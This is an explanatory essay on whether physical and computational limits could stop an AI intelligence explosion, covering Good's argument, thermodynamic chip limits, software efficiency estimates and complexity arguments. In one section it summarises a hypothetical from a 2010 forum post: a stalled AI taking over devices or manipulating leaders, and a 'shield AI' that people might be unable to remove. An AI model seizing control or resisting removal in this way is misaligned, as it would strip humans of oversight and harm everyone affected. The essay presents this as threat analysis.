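# Could limits on computation prevent an intelligence explosion, and could Friendly AI be solved in time?

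## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to prevent one

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems designing their own successors. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some critics argue that limits on hardware, mathematics or resources would stop AI from improving itself far beyond human level. Other writers accept that it could happen, and ask whether researchers will finish the theory needed to make self-improving AI safe before someone builds it. A few add that if both happened at nearly the same time, that would be a reason to suspect that our world is a computer simulation.

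### Good's argument

The standard statement of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and Good first described the explosion in 1959. Later authors usually quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

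1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer of machines than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than the one people designed, which is to say better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

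Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Repeating the steps yields a series of machines, each better than the last, but such a series need not explode. If the first redesign adds half of the original machine's capability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, capability rises forever but never reaches twice its starting value. The steps also leave open how long each redesign takes. To conclude that an explosion follows, one must also assume that the improvements stay large and that they keep coming quickly. Most arguments about limits are directed against one of those two assumptions.

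Good (1962) had given a reason to expect large improvements. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but adding a small percentage to that cost would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In his view, nothing special happens at human level, and there is no reason to expect progress to pause there.

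Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument is conditional and does not depend on it. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition has mattered more than his forecast.

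### Terms and units

General AI means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. This is a lower standard than Good's ultraintelligent machine, but a higher one than some researchers set for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It counts a system as superintelligent only if the system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

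Friendly AI is a general AI whose goals are reliably good for humans. The name dates from about 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation, published *Creating Friendly AI*. Most work on building such an AI is now called alignment.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note that later authors called Good's intelligence explosion the "Singularity". The institute took its name from this term. In futurism, the Singularity is the transformation that an intelligence explosion would bring. Mathematicians use the same word for a quantity reaching infinity in finite time, which is more clearly called "singular growth". An intelligence explosion could happen without singular growth, so a proof that no real quantity can become infinite would not rule one out. Ord is not sure that anyone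 in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite.

Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is five orders of magnitude more than 10^20 FLOP, or 100,000 times as much.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new software reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year. They call the figure conservative and warn that each factor is uncertain. Ten more years at that rate would multiply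 effective compute by ten billion. Limiting one factor would slow growth without ending it. If spending stayed flat, the other two would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year.

### Three ways for an explosion to fail

*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, asked what would follow if an intelligence explosion never came. LessWrong is an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of Friendly AI, and "FOOM" is its slang for an AI improving itself quickly and more or less without bound. The post did not argue that this wouldn't happen, but its author wanted readers to prepare in case it didn't, and could imagine three ways it might fail to happen within the next hundred years or so.

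One is a "human fail", in which humanity destroys itself or suffers some other catastrophe before anyone switches on an AI able to improve itself. Another is a "hardware fail", in which Moore's law, the trend of ever cheaper computing power, hits a physical limit, and even a very advanced intelligence cannot build computers much better than the supercomputers of, say, 2020. The computing power that a self-improving AI needs might then stay unaffordable for generations. The last is a "software fail", in which there is a limit on how efficiently any program can use a given number of operations. The machine could understand and rewrite its own source code, but no better code would exist.

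The list is incomplete, as its author acknowledged. For instance, it leaves out an AI that could keep improving but takes too long over each step. The "human fail" also differs from the others because it stops AI by removing the people who would build it, rather than through a limit on the technology. The growth rates above show no sign that hardware or software had stopped improving by 2026, but they do not show how far away the bounds are, which depends on physics and the theory of algorithms.

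The most useful part of the post is its example of an AI that stalls. The author imagines that then-current supercomputers run at 10^20 operations a second and that Yudkowsky's safety project of the time needs 10^36. That project, "coherent extrapolated volition", was a plan for an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then to act on it. In the example, an AI starts improving itself but hits a hard limit at 10^25, eleven orders of magnitude short of what the safety project needs. It might still be able to take over every electronic device that receives transmissions, including cars, satellites and factories, and by about 2020 perhaps homes, medical prosthetics, robotic soldiers and credit cards.

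These figures are invented. The author gave them "by way of illustration only" and expected them to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the human brain. On that scale, a machine at 10^25 has roughly the raw computing power of one to ten billion brains, about as many as there are people. Hutter insists at length that raw speed is not the same as intelligence, but an AI that "fails" at this level would still be powerful.

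Without the numbers, the remaining claim is that an AI may become dangerous at a level below the one at which it stops improving. The author gave two reasons. Operating systems were not secure even against casual vandals, and a moderately superhuman machine might understand politics well enough to manipulate leaders without breaking into anything. There is now some evidence on the first point. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI used AI to find and confirm nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Flaws of this type let an ordinary user of a machine gain greater control over it, and finding them did not require an intelligence explosion. OpenAI also used AI to draft the patches, so the work helps defenders too and does not settle whether attackers or defenders would win.

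### Three meanings of "prevent"

The claim that limits prevent the Singularity can mean any of three things, which differ greatly in plausibility and in what they would imply for safety.

The boldest claim is that AI is capped below human level, so general AI will never arrive. The human brain is a counterexample to the idea that physical law imposes such a cap. It is a physical object that does human-level intellectual work on about 20 watts, so physics allows that much intelligence in that volume at that power. Energy is not scarce on this scale either, since a data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as fifty million brains.

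The brain does not prove that silicon chips can match it, or that anyone will find the right program. Hutter's discussion depends on the assumption that a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate any physical process, including a brain. Most researchers accept this, though Genewein and colleagues note that Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. A critic can also make an engineering objection, that today's methods will stop improving before they reach human level. That could be true, but a different method could overcome this limit, which it could not do if the limit were a law of nature.

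A more moderate claim is that the ceiling lies somewhere above human level and that growth will stop when AI reaches it. The human brain is not evidence for or against this claim. One commenter on the 2010 post observed that engineers can copy nature up to roughly human level but have nothing to copy beyond that. Some ceiling very probably exists. Hutter shows how intelligence can have an upper bound using noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence can improve on. He finds no good argument that humans are close to the top even of the biological scale, though he cannot rule it out.

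Genewein and colleagues likewise think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones, because software has advantages that grow with computing power. Operators can run a program faster, copy it along with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of the copies. Even if no individual system could exceed human intelligence, a million copies of a system as capable as a skilled researcher, each working at several times human speed, would be a formidable organisation.

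The remaining claim is that AI passes human level and keeps improving, but too slowly to count as an explosion. Whether this is so depends on the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, offers a workable threshold, which AI meets if it compresses decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Growth can meet this standard without accelerating forever. Ord gives the example of AI that makes its own research run ten times as fast and never any faster. The shape of the growth curve stays the same, but each year brings a decade of progress at the old rate. An argument that rules out singular growth, or even steadily accelerating growth, may therefore still allow an explosion in this sense.

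### Why limits matter for timing

The AI date is when general AI arrives, and the safety date is when adequate safety theory arrives. The hope behind the Friendly AI programme was that the safety date would come first. The three claims about limits affect that hope in different ways.

If the ceiling were below human level, AI would never reach that level, and there would be no race between AI and safety work. A ceiling well above human level doesn't affect the race. AI reaches human level on the same day whether the ceiling is ten times or a million times higher, and the safety work has to be ready by then. The height of the ceiling does affect how much power an unsafe system could eventually have, but the stalled AI in the 2010 post illustrates that even a limited system may have enough power to be dangerous.

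Limits on speed give people more time to prepare. If scarce chips or slow experiments hold AI back before it reaches human level, human-level AI arrives later and safety researchers have longer to work. If the limits take effect only afterwards, human-level AI arrives no later, but people have longer to deal with systems slightly better than themselves before they face much better ones. Ord argues that rapid self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, and that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. Slower progress would preserve some of that chance. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. If they are right, even a limit that only delays the explosion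 has considerable value. How much depends on whether the limit also slows safety research, since a chip shortage that slowed safety experiments by the same factor would postpone both human-level AI and the solution to the safety problem.

The 2010 post also proposed a way to gain time deliberately. A "shield AI", only marginally Friendly and of limited power, would stop any other AI from seizing the world's computing resources until the Friendly AI theorists were ready. It would hunt down systems that grew too powerful too quickly, and fixed quotas would cap its own use of several thousand kinds of resource. A commenter replied that such a machine would need worldwide surveillance and a means of enforcement in every country, so its safeguards could hardly be much simpler than those of a Friendly AI.

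The author saw a further difficulty that arises only if the limits are real. People would eventually have to overpower the shield to switch on its Friendly successor. If the shield were already nearly as powerful as hardware or software allows, they might be unable to build anything strong enough to remove it.

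## How far hardware and software are from their physical limits

The laws of physics limit how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run and how much it can store. The best AI chips use about a million times the minimum energy and are vastly further from the limits on speed and storage. No comparable law covers software, so estimates of how far programs can improve rest mostly on comparisons with the human brain.

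### Energy, speed and storage

The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.87×10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5×10^20 bits.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so when a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1, the record of the old value has to go somewhere. The computer can move that record into another bit, but then the information hasn't been erased. If the record instead passes into the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises and the computer produces heat. Cooling the computer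 reduces the energy needed to erase each bit, but a refrigerator must then pump the heat into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can compute. To carry out a logical operation, a system has to change into a clearly distinguishable state. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05×10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each then runs proportionally slower.

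The Bekenstein bound limits the information a system of radius R and energy E can store to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light.

Lloyd applied these ideas to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy (E = mc², or 9×10^16 joules), the Margolus–Levitin bound would let it perform 5.4×10^50 operations a second. For its memory, Lloyd calculated the entropy of a litre of radiation with that much energy, which gives 2×10^31 bits. The Bekenstein bound for a radius of five centimetres is far looser, at about 10^42 bits. A one-kilogram computer would reach the Bekenstein bound only if compressed into a black hole, whose tiny radius would limit its memory to 4×10^16 bits.

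Nobody could build the ultimate laptop with any known technology. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors as heat would take about 4×10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the natural interactions between nuclei and electrons did the processing.

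Real machines are far below both figures. A chip that draws one kilowatt and performs 10^13 FLOP per joule achieves 10^16 FLOP a second. Even if each FLOP counts as a thousand logical operations, the chip's speed is 21 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and more than 31 below the ultimate laptop. The speed and storage bounds therefore place no practical constraint on AI. The Landauer limit is more relevant because conventional chips constantly erase bits, and their owners must pay for the electricity and remove the heat.

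### The room left in chips

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the organisation describes as a rough research note, converts the Landauer limit into a limit on chips:

1. At room temperature, one joule pays for about 3×10^20 bit erasures.
2. A FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one. With 8-bit numbers this loses 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose slightly more, so a round figure is 10 erasures per FLOP.
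3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 3×10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule.
5. The ratio is three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The second step is the least certain. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses about N bits if the circuit uses ideal reversible gates, and more realistically about N log N bits. For 10-bit numbers, the realistic formula gives about 33 erasures, or 10^-19 joules per FLOP, which leaves 6 orders of magnitude for improvement. Takahashi rounds the loss to 10^-18 joules, which would leave 5. The estimate of 6.5 is therefore near the top of a plausible range for conventional chips, but the range is fairly narrow.

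Takahashi's figures also help show where energy is wasted. A modern switch uses about 10^-17 joules each time it changes state, 3,500 times the Landauer limit. A FLOP on today's chips uses 10^-13 joules, the energy of 10,000 such switchings. Switches at the Landauer limit would therefore save about 3.5 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude. The other three would have to come from doing each FLOP with fewer switchings and using less energy to move data.

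Current chip technology will not get that far. Forethought cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the present approach to making chips could improve energy efficiency about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Further gains would require a different kind of device.

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, or 10^9 joules a second, could perform 10^22 FLOP a second at today's efficiency of 10^13 FLOP per joule, if every watt went into computation. With chips 200 times as efficient it could perform 2×10^24, and at Forethought's version of the Landauer limit 3×10^28. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, the low end of the estimates that Hutter cites, the first figure equals ten million brains and the last equals thirty trillion, or several thousand for every person alive. A training run of 10^29 FLOP would take nearly four months at today's efficiency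 and about three seconds at the limit.

A real data centre is less efficient than this. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the power use of a rack of 72 current Nvidia chips at about 140 kilowatts, plus half as much again for cooling and other systems. Each chip is rated at about 5×10^15 FLOP a second for 8-bit numbers, so the whole installation achieves about 1.7×10^12 FLOP per joule at best. This lower starting point leaves slightly more room for improvement, about seven orders of magnitude in total.

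### Adding energy and software

Better chips are one of three sources of effective compute in Forethought's estimate, and more chips are another. AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, and Forethought suggests this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy the economy captures by about 3,000. Together, these increases would allow AI to use 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the Sun's output would add about 9 more orders of magnitude. These limits don't show how soon anyone could build the chips and power stations.

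Forethought puts the room for better software at about 12 orders of magnitude. Since effective compute is a product, the orders of magnitude add up:

| Source of improvement | Room (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, close to the Landauer limit | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 32 |

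An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. If AI also improved chip design, the total could reach 18, and if AI and robots also built the chips, it could reach 23 or more. Forethought's estimates leave out human constraints such as regulation, and it warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

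Some of the four numbers are more certain than others. The energy of sunlight and the energy needed to erase a bit follow from well-tested physics, while the software figure depends on a forecast about a particular AI model and a judgement about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

### Testing the software figure

Forethought estimates that a person performs 10^24 FLOP of computation while growing up and learning, which corresponds to a brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for about thirty years. It assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, because that would make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a person's learning and GPT-6's training are comparable, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people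 do.

Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for going beyond the brain, based on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden. It is reasonable to expect some room above the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the material they learn from could be much better. Evolution was also a blind search that had to satisfy biological constraints, and people can combine what they know only through language. But none of these reasons yields a number by itself. The addition brings the total to 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

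The assumption about GPT-6 has not held up well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more.

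OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the company has not disclosed the model's size, and no published estimate of its training FLOP appears to exist, but a rough calculation is possible. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae says, without naming a source, that the run took 90 to 120 days. Each chip is rated at about 2.5×10^15 FLOP a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40 per cent of the rated speed. These figures give a total of between 6×10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double the total, but it would still be about two orders of magnitude below Forethought's assumption.

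Forecasts for other models support the same conclusion. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the large models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP and forecasts 2×10^28 for a model in 2028. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that chip supply would permit training runs of between 10^29 and 5×10^30 FLOP by the end of the decade. A run of 10^29 may still happen, but the model would by then be a successor to GPT-6.

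The effect on the software figure is easy to calculate, because the gap to a human lifetime is just the exponent minus 24:

| Assumed training run | Gap to a human lifetime | Total room for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP (Forethought) | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 2×10^28 FLOP | 4.3 | 8.3 to 14.3 | 11.3 |
| 10^27 FLOP (rough figure for Astra) | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |

If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP a second instead of 10^15, a lifetime takes 10^25 FLOP and each row loses one more order.

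A smaller gap does not mean that the limit is lower. If OpenAI reached a given level of ability with a hundredth of the expected computation, its researchers had already achieved two of the orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought counted as still to come. The comparison also depends on whether Astra is as capable as an educated adult. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believes that the company has reached AGI, but he also called AGI "this blurry thing" in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). If Astra still falls well short of people at some kinds of work, matching them would take more computation than OpenAI used, and the gap is wider than 3.

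Even the reduced estimate leaves a lot of room for improvement. Software efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, according to the figure from Genewein and colleagues given earlier. At that pace, an improvement of 10 orders of magnitude would take about 21 years, and the low estimate of 7 orders would take about 15. If AI researchers made this progress ten times as fast, it would take about two years.

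### The argument that it would not pay

Hippke's LessWrong post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that growth in AI capability will probably break down before a Singularity, because a machine that is physically possible may still cost more to run than anyone would pay. The post makes two main assumptions. The first is that the Landauer limit holds and nobody finds a practical way around it, so the energy for computation will always cost about one euro per 10^22 FLOP. The second is that general intelligence grows less than proportionally with computation. Hippke gives the first a probability of 90 per cent and the second about 80 per cent.

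Hippke gives several reasons for the second assumption. Splitting a task among processors is never perfectly efficient. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, adding processors can make the task at most ten times faster (Amdahl's law). A chip's power consumption rises faster than its speed. Copying a whole agent does not help much with most tasks either, because the copies cannot do sequential steps at the same time. Algorithms will also stop improving at some point. In Hippke's example, an AI with an intelligence of 200 points runs on one kilowatt, and a few more points might require ten times the power.

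A commenter objected that the price depends on current technology, and a rough calculation supports the objection. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, one euro buys 36 million joules. At Forethought's limit of 3×10^19 FLOP per joule, that energy would be enough for about 10^27 FLOP, 100,000 times as much as Hippke allows.

Even at Hippke's own price, the electricity for computation costs little compared with wages. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second performs about 3×10^22 FLOP in a year, and the electricity for that much computation would cost three euros. An AI could use thousands of times as much computation as a brain before its electricity bill exceeded a modest salary. This comparison leaves out the cost of chips, which is not part of an argument from thermodynamics.

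The claim about diminishing returns is more plausible. Commenters pointed out that as language models get larger, their measured performance improves less than proportionally. But test performance is not the same as usefulness. One commenter observed that gorillas have 56 per cent as many neurons in the cortex as humans, while a human is far more than twice as useful economically. Another asked why growth should break down before a Singularity and not afterwards, since even ten doublings beyond human level would transform the world.

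Hippke's example doesn't resolve this. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only three points, the 21 orders of magnitude that remain on Earth, using the lower software figure, would add about 63. That could mean a slightly better researcher or something far beyond any human, depending on how much ability a point represents, which nobody has measured.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the brain proves that learning can take little energy. By the age of twenty, a human brain has used about three megawatt-hours, which would cost 300 euros at the same electricity price. One participant replied that this leaves out evolution, which took millions of years and enormous resources to shape the 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The answer was that physics sets a minimum energy only for writing the information down, which is about six picojoules (trillionths of a joule)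 for 700 megabytes. That is correct about physical limits, but an engineer who doesn't know what to write must first find out, and the search could take a lot of energy. The same objection weakens Forethought's comparison of GPT-6 with a human lifetime, which also leaves out evolution.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* presents a more detailed argument for a low ceiling. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency, so matching it will use up most of the available improvement in AI hardware and leave little for a sudden takeoff. If the brain instead used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could improve by six orders of magnitude after matching it, perhaps very quickly.

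His reasoning begins with reliability. Erasing a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is almost as likely to fail as to succeed. (An electronvolt is 1.6×10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about one per cent, and Cannell estimates that reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

He then estimates how much power the brain's parts need. Sending signals along its wiring should take about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, roughly performs one multiplication. If it does this by counting charged particles, it needs about 100,000 of them for 8-bit precision, and all the synapses together use between 0.1 and 1 watt. Since the whole brain runs on about 10 watts by his estimate, he concludes that it is within an order of magnitude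 or so of the limit for a machine of its size. He puts the graphics chips of 2021 within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limit.

A reply on the same forum, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes each step. A computer needs a larger energy to hold a bit reliably, but physics allows it to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, rather than turning it all into heat. Multiplication does not have to work by counting charged particles. A digital 8-bit multiplication needs at least about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 on Cannell's account. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

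Cannell answered that conventional computers lose the whole energy of each bit, that their wiring wastes energy, and that the figure of 0.32 electronvolts ignores how engineers build real multipliers. He said that he had only ever meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This narrows his claim from one about thermodynamics to one about how people build computers, which a new invention could overturn.

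Specialists side with the reply on the narrower question of the Landauer limit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked several of them about it in 2020. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and expected this to be very far from the theoretical optimum. The physicist Jared Kaplan said that using the limit to bound the brain's computation was like bounding the number of fraudulent votes in an American election by the population of the world.

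Forethought's conversion gives a similar result. A brain that performs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second on 20 watts achieves 5×10^13 to 5×10^14 FLOP per joule. That is 5 to 50 times more efficient than today's chips, and roughly 5 to 6 orders of magnitude below the limit.

Even if Cannell is right about every machine that people will ever build, his claim concerns efficiency per watt, and a data centre can use far more power than a brain. He estimates that a machine equivalent to a brain but running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, so one gigawatt would power 100,000 of them. In a year, they could do as much thinking as 100 million people, if their owners could build such hardware and find enough useful work for it. A ceiling near the brain's efficiency would therefore be compatible with an intelligence explosion, but not with an AI that becomes vastly more capable without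 using more power.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. A reversible computer never discards information, so it would avoid most of the energy loss the limit requires. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly.

An example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is 1 only when the first two bits are both 1, which is the AND operation. An ordinary AND gate outputs a single bit, so one cannot tell from a 0 which inputs produced it. Because the Toffoli gate keeps the inputs, the computer can run the step backwards and recover its energy. Lloyd describes this as borrowing energy from a store such as a battery, using it in the gate and then returning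 it. When he wrote in 2000, engineers had already built reversible circuits that wasted considerably less energy than ordinary ones.

A reversible computer still uses energy when it erases its errors and resets its memory for new work. Keeping every intermediate result also takes extra space and steps. Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that designers would have to balance this overhead against the energy saved, and that the balance would shift as reversible devices became cheaper and better. He estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

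Cannell considers reversible computing too uncertain to include in forecasts. In the debate over his essay, he said that the field consisted, to a first approximation, of one researcher and some graduate students, and that engineers had not agreed that the technology could work in practice. The small budget may mean that companies see little promise in reversible computing, or that nobody has yet tried very hard to develop it. These accounts date from several years before 2026, so they don't cover any progress since. Reversible computing is a reason not to treat the Landauer limit as final, but it has not yet increased what a data centre can do.

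### Whether the limit rules out only a very fast takeoff

A more modest position is that AI will go far beyond human level, but the limit will affect how fast this happens. If existing chips are close to what conventional technology allows, an AI cannot make itself much more powerful by redesigning them. It would need more chips and electricity, and factories and power stations take years to build. Cannell holds roughly this view. He argues against a scenario in which an AI in training rewrites itself within hours or days, on the same machines, and becomes at least hundreds of times more capable. He expects mostly smooth progress towards a Singularity around 2048.

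His critics replied that the scenario could happen in several ways and that he would have to rule out all of them. For example, a slightly superhuman AI might design much better hardware and have people build it, which would take longer than a few days but could still be fast by historical standards. Takahashi argues from thermodynamics that physics does not prohibit an ordinary commercial device that computes as much as a brain, but that performance far beyond human level would take a large amount of energy on conventional computers.

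The main gap in the argument about speed is software. The Landauer limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit. It doesn't determine how many bits a program must erase to solve a problem, and better code can reduce that number without new chips or power. Cannell thinks software has little room to improve too, because the brain's algorithms are already good and his earlier predictions about large neural networks came true. But he describes this part of his argument as "softer and less quantitative". If an AI made training more efficient by just the three orders of magnitude that separate Astra's estimated training run from a human lifetime, the same 100,000 chips could repeat that run in two or three hours instead of 90 to 120 days.

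## Whether intractable problems cap intelligence

Even a computer at the limits of physics could not solve some problems, but an AI could far outdo people without a method that works in the hardest cases. A few critics conclude from these problems that extra computing power, and perhaps extra intelligence, soon brings little benefit. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but it concerns methods that must work in the hardest cases.

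### Undecidable and intractable problems

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example, which Alan Turing published in 1936, is determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, then stops if H's answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops". H would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist, however fast the computer is.

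Undecidability rules out a method that works in every case, but particular cases may still be solvable. No program can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, yet in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified it.

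Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. If the time a task takes doubles with each added element, 10 more elements make it take about a thousand times as long, and 20 more make it take about a million times as long. The table shows how much a millionfold increase in computing power helps when running time grows at different rates.

| How cost grows with size N | Gain from a million times more compute |
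|---|---|
| In proportion to N | a task 1,000,000 times larger |
| As N² | a task 1,000 times larger |
| As N³ | a task 100 times larger |
| As 2^N | about 20 more elements |

On the lower estimate given earlier, AI on Earth could still gain about 21 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Even if all of it were used on a task of the last kind, the largest solvable problem would grow by only about 70 elements.

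Many practical problems seem to belong in the last row. One is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Anyone can quickly check whether a given route is at most, say, 1,000 kilometres long, but finding such a route is much harder. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

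Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) notes that the question is still open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of unpublished AI breakthroughs, but nobody has confirmed any.

### The case for a cap

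In 2016, the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected AI to surpass people in 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially without check. One reason he gives in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". If computing power doubles every year and the computation a task requires doubles with each added element, the computer can handle one more element each year. If the required computation grows faster than that, progress slows down.

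The usual reply is that AI programs rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that give good answers quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Walsh anticipates this reply and argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman AI could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problem.

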